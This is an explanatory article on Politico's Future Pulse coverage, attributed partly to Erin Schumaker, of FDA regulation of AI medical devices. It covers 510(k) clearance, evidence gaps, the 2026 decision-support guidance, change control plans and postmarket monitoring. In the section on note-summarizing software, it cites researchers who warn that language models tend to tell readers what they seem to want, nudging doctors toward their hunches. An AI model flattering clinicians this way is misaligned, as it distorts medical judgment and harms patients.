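# Erin Schumaker's reporting on FDA oversight of AI-enabled medical devices

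## Schumaker's coverage and the basics of FDA device regulation

Erin Schumaker is a health reporter at Politico, a US news organization that covers politics and policy. She and several other journalists have written Future Pulse, Politico's newsletter on health technology and innovation. Between late 2023 and early 2025, the newsletter's reporters repeatedly covered how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, handles products that use artificial intelligence (AI).

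Schumaker mostly reports the concerns of researchers and former officials. They say that the FDA lets AI devices onto the market with little published evidence, and that some software that influences medical decisions falls outside its rules. They also doubt that the agency has the staff or legal powers to monitor these products once doctors start using them. Their proposals range from a larger FDA with new authority to private certification of low-risk tools.

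Schumaker joined Politico on January 3, 2023, according to a staff memo reprinted in *Politico hires Insider's Schumaker for health care team* (Roush, 2023). She had been science editor at Insider, and before that spent a decade as a health reporter, covering Covid-19 for ABC News and the opioid crisis and gun violence for HuffPost. On her website, she describes her beat at Politico as "the future of health", which is much broader than the FDA or AI.

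### Who wrote what

Each issue of Future Pulse has a shared byline at the top, and the separate items below it usually have none. If Schumaker's name is on an issue, she worked on it, but she may not have written the item about the FDA.

*If AI steers a doctor wrong, who pays?* (Payne, Reader and colleagues, 2023), published on November 30, 2023, is about who compensates a patient when a doctor follows bad advice from an AI tool. Schumaker wrote it with Daniel Payne, Ruth Reader, Carmen Paun and Evan Peng. In an issue in late January 2024, Payne, Paun, Schumaker and Reader covered a paper on AI that summarizes doctors' notes. The FDA had signaled that it would not treat this kind of software as a device.

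Two later issues that year deal directly with the agency. *Advice for the FDA on regulating AI* (Reader, Payne and Schumaker, 2024), published on September 3, gathered proposals for reform. *AI's future at the FDA* (Reader, Payne and Schumaker, 2024), published on December 11, described a think tank's policy agenda for health AI. Schumaker is also listed third on *Who's who in Trump's AI orbit* (Reader, Paun and colleagues, 2025), which went through the views of people close to Donald Trump and was published on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office.

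Reader (2024) alone wrote Politico's best-known article on the subject, *Artificial intelligence is making critical health care decisions. The sheriff is MIA*, published on February 18, 2024, about regulators who wanted more people and more power. On January 10, 2025, *Demystifying AI* (Reader and Paun, 2025) covered the FDA's draft guidance. Schumaker's name appears in that issue only among the contacts for tips and feedback.

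Credits inside the text also suggest that Reader did much of the FDA reporting. The newsletter often names the reporter who did an interview. In *AI needs rules to transform health care* (Reader and Payne, 2025), Kenneth Mandl of Boston Children's Hospital "told Ruth" about the commercial pressures on medical AI. Robert Califf, who ran the FDA under President Joe Biden, also spoke to Reader about the subject after leaving office (POLITICO, 2025). An interview from the same winter credited to Schumaker, in *NIH's unfinished business* (Schumaker, Svirnovskiy and Payne, 2025), was with the departing director of the National Institutes of Health about plans to reorganize that agency. However, the FDA items in the issues that Schumaker shared have no such credits, so anyone on the byline could have written them.

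*AI's whirlwind week* (Reader, Payne and Paun, 2025), published on January 14, 2025, includes a Q&A under the line "Ruth chatted with Erin". The answers include a forecast that the health department under Trump might go further in monitoring AI after it reaches the market. The Q&A does not label the speakers, but the answers are most likely Reader's, since Reader is on the byline and Schumaker is not. The forecast should therefore not be attributed to Schumaker.

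No article on the FDA's oversight of AI devices with Schumaker as the sole author has turned up, either from 2025 and 2026 or from earlier. The closest is a podcast episode, POLITICO's *An AI decision maker in your emergency room?*, in which she talks with Paun about a $3 million Defense Department project to find the best human decision-making attributes for AI to imitate. The episode is not about the FDA. The policy views in the newsletter items are those of the people the reporters quote and paraphrase, and there is no basis for attributing any of them to Schumaker.

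### How a Future Pulse item works

A typical item starts from something new, such as a journal paper, a report or a speech. The reporters give its main claim in a sentence or two, explain its importance under the label "Why it matters," and then add what other people have proposed or what may happen next. Some items rely on a single document, but in the September 2024 item, Reader and colleagues draw on a study of authorized devices, a former FDA commissioner, an adviser to the health department, a former FDA official and a Harvard professor in about 400 words.

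A busy reader of this coverage learns, usually within days, that a paper exists, who is behind it and roughly what it found. The reporters attribute claims carefully and mention relevant affiliations, such as the former FDA official's current job at Google. Readers who follow the items in order can also see who was pressing for what as one administration replaced another.

The September item includes no reply from the FDA and doesn't explain how the researchers decided whether a device had evidence behind it. It also confuses the question of whether the FDA asks for enough evidence with the question of whether it reviews a product at all. The study found gaps in the published evidence for devices, all of which the FDA had authorized, but the reporters present it as the latest protest about "the lack of regulation of AI tools". Readers need to know how device regulation works to tell the two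 issues apart, though the reporters can reasonably assume that knowledge in a newsletter for health-policy professionals.

### When software is a medical device

The FDA is responsible for the safety and effectiveness of medical devices, including software whose maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The software may run by itself on an ordinary computer, as a program that reads scans does, or be part of a machine. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) gives everyday examples of AI in such products: tools that help find tumors on images or identify abnormal heart rhythms, wearable heart monitors, and apps that help patients manage diabetes.

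Much health software falls outside the definition. The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, took several kinds out of the FDA's reach, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a brief written for Congress, lists them:

- software for running a health care facility;
- software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection to diagnosing or treating disease;
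- electronic patient records;
- software that only transfers, stores, converts or displays certain data and results;
- some clinical decision support software, meaning programs that give clinicians information or recommendations about a patient.

The last exemption applies only if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation rather than simply accept it.

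So the technique does not determine whether a product is a device. A product that fills gaps in an appointment book and one that looks for strokes on brain scans could use the same kind of model, but only the second would be a device. Schumaker and colleagues noted that about 65 percent of the 2,425 hospitals in a 2023 survey reported using predictive AI. The main uses were predicting how inpatients would fare, flagging outpatients at high risk, and scheduling. Scheduling is plainly outside the FDA's remit. For the other two uses, whether a product falls within it depends on what the product does and what its maker claims for it.

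### Risk classes and the timing of review

The FDA's requirements for a device depend largely on its class. Class I covers low-risk devices such as tongue depressors, Class II covers moderate-risk devices, and Class III covers high-risk devices such as implanted pacemakers. Makers of devices in every class must meet general controls, which include registering with the FDA, following rules on manufacturing quality and reporting adverse events.

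The classes differ most in what a maker must do before selling a device. A Class III device generally needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Most AI devices so far have been in Class II, where makers usually seek 510(k) clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A novel device of low or moderate risk can instead go through de novo classification.

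All of this is premarket review, which happens at one point in time. The FDA examines a particular version of a product and expects it to stay largely the same in use, as the Congressional Research Service explains. If the maker later wants to change it significantly, the agency generally requires another submission. Postmarket monitoring, which tracks how a device performs after it goes on sale, has a smaller role. It relies partly on adverse event reports, which work best when something visibly goes wrong. If an algorithm misses slightly more tumors each year, people may never notice and report the problem.

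### Locked algorithms, adaptive algorithms and drift

A one-time review suits a hip implant better than it suits software that learns. The FDA defines AI broadly, to include statistical models, expert systems that follow if-then rules, and machine learning, according to the law firm Cooley's *AI/ML-Based Medical Device Regulatory Handbook*. In machine learning, developers give the software many examples rather than writing out the rules. The examples might be scans that radiologists have already marked, and the software adjusts its internal settings until its answers match theirs closely enough. AI products have sometimes produced inaccurate and even potentially harmful treatment recommendations, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *How FDA Regulates Artificial Intelligence in Medical Products*.

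Regulators care a great deal about whether those settings change after training. A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input until its maker changes it, so the same X-ray would get the same score today and next year. An adaptive algorithm keeps changing as it learns from new data, so next year's score may differ. The new score may well be better, but the tests that the FDA saw before sale were done on an earlier version, and two hospitals that bought the same product could end up with different versions.

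Performance drift is a change in a device's accuracy over time, often because the patients, the equipment or medical practice have changed. It can affect even a locked algorithm, which does not itself change.

Suppose a locked program catches 90 percent of the tumors on chest scans and correctly passes 90 percent of the healthy scans. In a hospital where 200 of every 1,000 patients scanned have a tumor, it raises 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 69 percent of its alarms are right. Then the hospital begins screening the general public, and only 50 of every 1,000 patients scanned have a tumor. The program now raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32 percent are right, even though its code hasn't changed. A new scanner could make the results even worse by lowering the 90 percent figures themselves.

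This goes unnoticed unless someone checks for it. In the hospital survey, 61 percent tested their AI for accuracy and 44 percent tested it for bias, meaning worse results for some groups of patients than for others. Wealthier hospitals that could build their own tools were more likely to run these tests than hospitals that bought their tools from outside. The researchers worried that patients at the poorer hospitals might also differ most from those the software was designed for.

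### How many AI devices there are

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page publicly lists AI-enabled devices authorized for sale in the United States. The agency says the list is meant to guide developers and provide transparency. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted approximately 1,450 devices since the first in 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports 1,614 entries after the FDA's September 4, 2026 update, with more than 1,200 of them, or 76 percent, in radiology.

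Any such number lags behind the market because the FDA updates the list irregularly. *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025) notes that the agency made no update between September 2024 and July 2025. The tilt toward imaging is a steadier finding. In a study of the whole list through the end of 2025, covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, growth was "concentrated in image-rich diagnostic specialties" and limited in many other fields that treat large numbers of patients.

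As of mid-2026, the list included no devices that used generative AI, the kind that writes text and answers questions. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorized any such device. In March, the agency gave a patient-facing application from the company RecovryAI its breakthrough designation, but that does not permit the company to sell it. The FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper, open for comment until October 19, how it should test generative AI devices before they reach patients and monitor them afterwards. Most devices on the list use an older, narrower kind of AI, and most reached the market through 510(k) clearance.

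## How AI devices reach the market

Nearly every AI device sold in the United States reached the market through 510(k) clearance. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the 903 devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024 and found that 877 had taken this route. Another 22 had gone through de novo classification, two had premarket approval, and two were exempt from 510(k).

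The pathway takes its name from the section of federal law that requires a company to notify the FDA before it sells a new device. The company compares its product with an earlier device, called the predicate, which can't be one that needs premarket approval.

### A 510(k) submission, step by step

Suppose a company has written software that looks for bleeding on brain scans and moves the suspicious ones to the top of a radiologist's queue. It first has to choose a predicate, and an earlier program that sorts scans by urgency is the obvious candidate. The FDA scientists Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* that this choice determines the new product's class, the information the FDA will expect, and the special controls, which are extra requirements for that type of device. A company that isn't sure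 of its predicate can ask the agency before it applies.

The company then shows that the two products have the same intended use, or general purpose, which here is helping a radiologist decide which scan to read first. If the company also wanted its software to diagnose the cause of the bleeding, a program that only sorts scans would no longer serve as a predicate.

The new product can use a different technology from the predicate, such as a neural network instead of hand-written rules, as long as the difference raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the data show that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate. Whatever technology sorting software uses, the questions are how many bleeds it misses, how many false alarms it raises and how fast it works.

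Most of the work in preparing an FDA submission is gathering evidence. According to Petrick and colleagues, a submission for imaging AI usually describes the model, how the company trained it and what data it used. It also reports a standalone test, in which the company runs the software on scans with known answers and counts the errors. If a doctor has to interpret the output, the FDA generally wants a reader study too, in which several doctors read the same set of cases to show the agency how the software performs when doctors use it.

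The FDA scientists put most weight on keeping test data separate from training data. If scans from one patient appear in both sets, the software is tested partly on data it has already learned from. A subtler problem arises when a company takes all its scans from one hospital and splits them at random. The test scans then come from the same machines and practices as the training scans, so the results can look better than they would elsewhere. Petrick and colleagues recommend testing on scans from different hospitals, or at least from a different period.

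Companies may also test a device on a higher proportion of sick patients than a clinic would see, since testing for a rare disease would otherwise require far more scans. This inflates the share of the device's alarms that are correct, but doesn't distort the share of tumors it catches or of healthy scans it passes.

The FDA clears the device if the evidence satisfies the agency. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 and reports a median wait of 151 days for 510(k) clearance.

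### The other two routes

A company without a suitable predicate can seek de novo classification, which requires showing that its product is safe and effective in its own right. The median wait in 2024 was 372 days. When the FDA grants a request, it creates a new device type with its own special controls, and later companies can cite the first product as their predicate. For example, an order that took effect in June 2026 formally classified machine-learning software that takes measurements from radiology images. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* notes that other makers of such software can now use 510(k).

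Premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, involves no comparison with a predicate.

### How an AI device can descend from one without AI

The FDA compares a new device only with its predicate. For example, one program might measure the heart on ultrasound after a technician traces the outline by hand. A second might trace the outline using fixed rules, with its maker citing the first as the predicate. A third might use a neural network trained on thousands of scans, with its maker citing the second. All three take the same measurement for the same purpose, so each new program can pass the comparison, even though the third learned from data and the first two did not.

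The AI devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway in 2024 relied on 141 different primary predicates, and Almarie and colleagues found that 50 of them, more than a third, were not AI devices. They counted a predicate as AI only if it was on the FDA's list. The agency compiles that list largely by looking for AI-related terms in public documents, so a few of the 50 may contain AI without being listed. Half the predicates had been on the market for 2.2 years or less.

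A predicate without AI is not a flaw in itself, because the new product still has to pass its own tests. The more serious worry is that new devices inherit weak evidence from their predicates. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, said in an article reposted by Awesome Capital (2024) that the older technology "would have had clinical validation the first time it got approved". That may often be true, but 137 of the 141 predicates had come through 510(k) themselves, so the original validation, if there was one, is usually at least two steps back in the chain of predicates and concerned a different product. Windecker and colleagues point out that a company may even cite a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

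### How much evidence is public

In September 2024, Future Pulse reported that 42 percent of the 521 AI devices in a *Nature Medicine* review lacked published clinical validation data. Researchers at the University of North Carolina led the review. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported the count as 226 devices, or 43.4 percent, all authorized between 1995 and 2022. The researchers asked the FDA and developers to publish more data and prioritize prospective studies, which follow patients from the start of the study rather than drawing on old records.

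Windecker and colleagues did a similar analysis of the larger set of 903 devices, using the documents on the FDA's website. They found a clinical performance study for 505 devices. For 218, the documents stated that there had been no such study, and for 180, the documents didn't mention whether there had been one. The last two groups make up 44 percent of the total, close to the earlier figure.

The studies that did exist were often hard to judge. Of the 505, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomization, and 12 were randomized trials, which assign the new tool by chance. The documents gave no design for the other 259. Only 145 reported any results by sex, and 117 by age. A hospital with many elderly patients would therefore struggle to find out whether most of these products work for those patients.

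Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, used a much stricter standard. They looked for registered trials and found them for 34 devices, only three of which had been tested on outcomes such as deaths, serious illness or readmissions. They relied on trial links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed trials that the summaries left out, but they would have to have missed a great many to change the overall finding. Software can be very accurate at finding something on a scan without helping patients live longer, and for nearly all of these devices nobody has published a test of whether it does.

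### What missing data says about safety

A device with no published clinical study may still have been tested. The public sees only a summary of what the FDA reviews, and a company may have run its software on thousands of stored scans without publishing the results. Some products also need less evidence than others, and a prospective trial would make little sense for software that stores images. Shah noted that radiology devices made up more than half of those without published validation, and that most of these help store and transmit images.

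Recalls offer a rough check on whether the gap matters. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the same 903 devices and compared their recall rates:

| Clinical study in the public documents | Devices | Recalled by August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Stated that there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
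| Not mentioned | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Much of the threefold difference may come from the kinds of product in each group. Makers recalled 12 percent of devices that combined software with hardware and 2 percent of those that were software alone, and a scanner can fail for reasons unrelated to its algorithm. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other factors, devices whose documents mentioned no study had a recall risk about 39 percent higher than devices with one, with a plausible range from 16 percent lower to about three and a half times as high. They conclude that missing information is associated with more recalls. I think the data lean that way, but 43 recalls are too few to settle the question.

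The argument for 510(k) is that it saves companies from proving the same thing repeatedly. Once the FDA has identified the risks of a device type and set special controls, later products must meet those controls, and a standard test lets reviewers compare them with devices already on sale. Petrick and colleagues say that such benchmarks can reduce the need for new clinical studies. This seems reasonable for a modest improvement to a familiar tool, but less convincing for a product that does much more than its predicate or that hospitals will use on quite different patients. In those cases, the missing data matter because buyers can't check the FDA's judgment without them.

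### Software that summarizes doctors' notes

The FDA reviewed all the devices in these studies, but other software never goes through FDA review. The January 2024 issue of Future Pulse covered such software. In it, Payne and colleagues reported on a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA* by University of Maryland researchers, who argued that the FDA had shown AI developers how to avoid its oversight.

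In September 2022, the FDA issued guidance that took a narrow view of the exemption for clinical decision support software. The agency treated software as a device if it gave a clinician one specific answer rather than a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. A program that only summarized a patient's records did neither, so it seemed to fall outside the rules. Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write fluent summaries of almost anything. Katherine Goodman, Daniel Morgan and their co-author called the guidance an unintentional "roadmap" for avoiding regulation, according to the University of Maryland School of Medicine.

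They argued that summaries can do harm. A summary has to leave things out, and its wording can nudge a doctor toward one diagnosis. Language models also tend to produce what the reader seems to want, which could reinforce a doctor's hunch. Small errors matter too, since a doctor who relies on the summary may never open the original notes.

The researchers wanted standards that test for these problems as well as for general accuracy, and clinical trials before hospitals adopt the tools widely. They also asked the FDA to clarify its criteria for software that lets doctors ask open-ended questions about a patient. Goodman told EHRIntelligence that this kind is the riskiest and probably the most useful. Payne and colleagues also reported the commentary's caveat that the FDA might need new authority from Congress to regulate summaries at all.

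The commentary makes a good case that summaries can affect care, but it doesn't establish how often they cause harm and calls for studies to find out.

### The 2026 guidance

The FDA then moved in the other direction, replacing the 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, without first asking for public comment. Some companies and politicians, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had complained that the 2022 version added conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

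The law itself has not changed. To be exempt, software must still meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyzes medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently.

The biggest change is in how the FDA treats software that gives a single answer. The agency still considers such software a device, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. This is called enforcement discretion, and the FDA can withdraw it. The agency did not define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes, so developers have to work from the examples.

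For example, software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can now go on sale without FDA review, but it still needs review if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA doesn't say how short the prediction period must be before the software needs review. They are lawyers who advise device companies and welcome much of the guidance, but they question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

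In another example, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, software may draft a summary of a radiologist's written findings for the report, "including a specific diagnostic recommendation" based on clinical guidelines. In 2022, such a summary seemed to escape FDA review because it offered no specific diagnosis. Now it can include one and still escape FDA review if a health professional reviews, revises and finalizes the text. This safeguard depends on the doctor, whom Goodman and her colleagues expected the summary to sway.

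Software that reads the scan itself is still regulated as a device, a researcher told AuntMinnie in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. So the guidance changes little for most of the products on the FDA's list.

### Harrison.ai's petition

Harrison.ai, which makes AI for reading chest X-rays and brain scans, petitioned the FDA in October 2025 to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review. The exemption would have covered software that detects disease on scans, helps diagnose it, or sorts scans by urgency. To qualify, a company would have needed at least one earlier clearance in a related category, and would have had to train users and monitor the product after sale. Its other obligations, such as quality controls and adverse event reports, would have stayed in place.

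The law allows such exemptions when the FDA decides that a 510(k) isn't necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. It also treats a petition as granted if the agency doesn't respond within 180 days, as the FDA explained in *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025). The agency refused this petition on April 1, 2026, about three weeks before the deadline.

Harrison.ai mainly argued that patients are waiting for tools that already exist. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 U.S. radiologists by 2033 and says that AI assists with only about 1 percent of U.S. diagnostic radiology tasks. Its software can look for more than 100 findings on a scan, but its nine U.S. clearances cover 13. Harrison.ai argued that a company that has already satisfied the FDA can be trusted to expand a product under close monitoring.

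The FDA did not accept that one clearance proves so much, because detecting a suspicious spot and judging whether it is cancer are different tasks that need different data and tests. The agency also had evidence from its own files. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, over several years, the FDA put every 510(k) submission under one product code for this kind of software on hold, for reasons that included problems with performance testing or results. Many of the companies that made these submissions already had a clearance for similar software.

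The two sides also disagreed about whether radiologists would notice if a product went wrong. Harrison.ai said they would, because they look at the same images. The FDA replied that when software flags a spot on a screening mammogram, for example, the doctor often can't tell whether it is right without a biopsy. The company also cited the small number of adverse events, but the agency replied that false positives and similar failures aren't recorded as adverse events, according to Aguilar (2026) in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*. The FDA added that its own reviews may be one reason the number is low.

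Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would let entirely new products into clinics without review, not just small changes to existing ones.

The FDA has the stronger argument, at least on the petition as written. If experienced companies keep submitting inadequate tests, past success is a poor substitute for checking the next product. Harrison.ai takes the same figure as a sign that the agency asks for too much. It wants the FDA to accept standalone tests in place of expensive reader studies and to give more weight to data from other countries. The agency suggested that companies could get some of what they wanted through predetermined change control plans, which let them agree on future updates in advance. Harrison.ai replied that these plans don't reduce the evidence required.

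## How devices are updated and monitored after clearance

After the FDA clears an AI device, its maker may want to retrain it on more scans, and its performance may decline as hospitals buy new equipment and treat different patients. The FDA has a detailed system for handling planned changes but a much weaker one for detecting these declines.

### Planned changes

510(k) clearance typically takes about five months, so a company that retrained its software twice a year and sought clearance each time would almost always have a submission pending. In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed that companies instead describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) when they first apply. The agency would review the plan along with the device.

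Congress gave these plans a firm legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change consistent with an authorized plan needs no new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes the new version for manufacturers. The agency has authorized plans for devices on all three routes to market, according to Healthcare Dive.

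A plan has three parts. An example in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) helps show what goes into them. In it, a hypothetical program reads hospital patients' chest X-rays and moves those with a possibly misplaced feeding tube up the radiologist's queue. Its maker has tested it on certain X-ray machines and wants it to work on others.

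The description of modifications lists each change the maker intends to make and how well the changed software must perform. In this case, the program must perform as well on the new machines as on the old ones. The description also states how often the maker will update the software, whether updates will be manual or automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test.

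In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will collect X-rays from the new machines, establish the right answer for each image, and keep the test images separate from the training images. It sets the passing score in advance. It then compares the retrained program with both the original and the latest version, which makes it harder for a series of small declines in performance to go unnoticed. If the program fails and the maker can't fix the problem, it must record the failure and drop the change. The protocol also covers how the maker will tell users about an update and monitor the product afterwards.

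The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. For example, retraining on images from a new machine might make the program less accurate on images from an old one.

A plan can cover an adaptive algorithm that updates itself. The FDA says it will consider such plans and suggests that makers limit how far the software can change.

### What still needs a new submission

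The FDA gives several invented examples of where a plan's coverage ends:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding tube software | Working with more X-ray machines | Also looking for collapsed lungs |
| Skin lesion software for primary care | Running on phones whose cameras meet set specifications | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving results directly to patients |
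| Intensive care monitor | Raising fewer false alarms while still catching about as many emergencies | Predicting an emergency before it begins |
| Ventilator software | Better settings for one group of patients, tested as planned | The same improvement, tested against a different standard |

In one example, a retrained program finds collapsed lungs as accurately as it finds misplaced tubes, but the maker still needs the FDA's permission because the plan didn't mention collapsed lungs. The ventilator example shows that the method used to make a change matters too. A maker that departs from its own protocol will probably need a new submission, and selling the changed device without one can lead to seizure of the device or an injunction. Changing the plan generally requires a submission as well.

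Section 515C also requires a competitor that uses the device as its predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorized, not one the maker has since updated under the plan. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

None of this detects performance drift, so although a maker can list drift as a reason to retrain, someone still has to measure it. The FDA asks applicants whether they have a plan to monitor performance in real use and, if not, why they don't need one. The agency doesn't consider it a violation if a maker never carries out the changes it planned, so a company could have permission to retrain a failing program and not do it.

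### Adverse event reports, recalls and section 522 orders

The FDA monitors devices after clearance mainly through adverse event reports, a system older than nearly all AI devices. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain adverse events, and the FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again.

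A device can also be recalled, but only after someone finds a problem. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of AI devices cleared through July 2023, found adverse event reports for 5.2 percent of them and recalls for 5.8 percent. Both rates were lower than for 510(k) devices without AI. They may be lower because software on a screen does less physical harm than a surgical tool, or because people rarely recognize and report its errors.

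The FDA can also order a manufacturer to collect data under section 522 of the same act. This power covers only certain moderate- and high-risk devices, including those whose failure could have serious consequences, those with significant use in children, those that stay in the body for more than a year, and those that keep people alive outside a clinic. A typical program that reads scans in a hospital could qualify only if its failure could have serious consequences or it has significant use in children. Sandalow and colleagues note that continuing monitoring requirements are less common for 510(k) devices than for those that came through the other two routes, and nearly all AI devices came through 510(k).

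### What MAUDE shows about AI devices

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues tested how well MAUDE works for AI devices. They linked records of cleared AI devices to adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023, counted the reports by product and type, checked for missing information, and read some of the written accounts. The abstract mentions about 950 devices, but the final data set has 823 devices and 943 reports.

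Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports, or 63 percent. Neither reads scans, although about three-quarters of the devices on the FDA's list are in radiology. According to the paper, fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of reports, but this doesn't match its table, in which the top four product codes account for 82 percent.

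The researchers caution that these two products aren't necessarily worse than others. MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate, and a company with many reports may be more conscientious about filing them. A low count doesn't show that a device is safe, either. A remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both were of failures to send emergency alerts.

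The categories can also be misleading. Companies classified 857 reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. The written accounts in both death reports gave no sign that the device was to blame. One injury report concerned a heart analysis that missed a problem, and the company traced the error to a human analyst.

Many reports lacked basic facts. The date of the event was missing from 32 percent, compared with 22 percent for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30 percent, compared with 13 percent. None gave the location, which matters because the same software may work well in one hospital and badly in another. But a few products supplied most of the reports, so these gaps may have more to do with how a few companies fill in forms than with AI.

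Better forms could fix the missing facts, but each report would still describe one event, and many AI errors show up only across a group of patients. If a program gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, it hasn't necessarily malfunctioned, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If only 30 of 100 such patients are ill, something is wrong, but no single case reveals it. Babic and colleagues conclude that the current system is insufficient for assessing the safety and effectiveness of AI devices. Their argument is strong on this point because it doesn't depend on the quality of the reports.

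### How many patients it takes to detect drift

Even a hospital that looks for drift may struggle to find it. Staff would probably notice a rise in false alarms, as in the earlier chest scan example, because they follow up on alarms anyway. Missed cases are harder to spot because a patient whose condition the detector misses looks like a healthy one until someone diagnoses it another way.

Suppose a new scanner cuts a detector's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it catches, from 90 to 80 percent, which doubles the number of missed cases. If 2 percent of the people screened have the disease, the detector now catches about 16 of the 20 sick people in every 1,000, instead of 18. Catching only 16 is weak evidence of a problem, because a detector with 90 percent sensitivity would catch 16 or fewer about 13 percent of the time by chance.

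With 100 confirmed cases, the hospital could much more easily distinguish a worsened detector from one that still works properly. If it raised the alarm when the detector caught 83 or fewer, it would flag a properly working detector about 2 percent of the time and the worsened one about 81 percent of the time. But at 2 percent prevalence, finding 100 cases takes about 5,000 patients, and the hospital has to follow up all of them, including everyone the detector passed. A program that screens 1,000 people a year would need five years. Checking for the same drop in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients would require screening about 50,000 people.

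Hospitals could get an answer sooner by pooling their data, but the pooled results could hide a fault at one hospital unless someone also compared the hospitals. Another option is to monitor the images going into the software, which doesn't require confirmed diagnoses. A sudden change in the images is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen.

### Proposals for routine monitoring

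Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to send the FDA an update every three months if anything relevant has changed. A company would report significant new training data and major changes in where hospitals use its product or which patients they use it on. It would also check whether the software treats similar patients alike and how well it works for different groups. These updates would give the FDA information that MAUDE lacks, but they could miss changes in a hospital's patients that the manufacturer doesn't know about.

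In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, Coleman and Pencina (2025) propose a narrower, voluntary system focused on devices whose outputs can vary unpredictably and could seriously harm patients. For software that adapts to new data, they suggest repeating the tests from the original FDA review, often at first and less often if the results stay stable. Repeating the tests is inexpensive because the test data already exist, and it could catch errors that an adaptive algorithm has learned from new data. It would not catch drift in a locked algorithm, because the algorithm gives the same answers on the old test scans even when the patients have changed. However, the proposal allows hospitals to add tests on their own data.

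Coleman and Pencina would have electronic health record systems collect errors and other warning signs during normal use of software whose design makes its outputs vary. Hospitals with the same device would share summary results, but not patients' records, through a registry. Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Those risks may persuade careful companies, but a company that suspects its product is getting worse has less reason to volunteer.

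### Whether the FDA has the authority

The FDA has said that it has limited power to order monitoring and lacks the resources to expand this work much, according to Coleman and Pencina. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the exact legal changes it needs to oversee AI devices and report them to Congress. Congress later ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new authority to monitor performance and patient safety after deployment. The report was due within 90 days of the passage of the FDA's fiscal 2026 funding. The Congressional Research Service described this order in June 2026 but did not mention a completed report.

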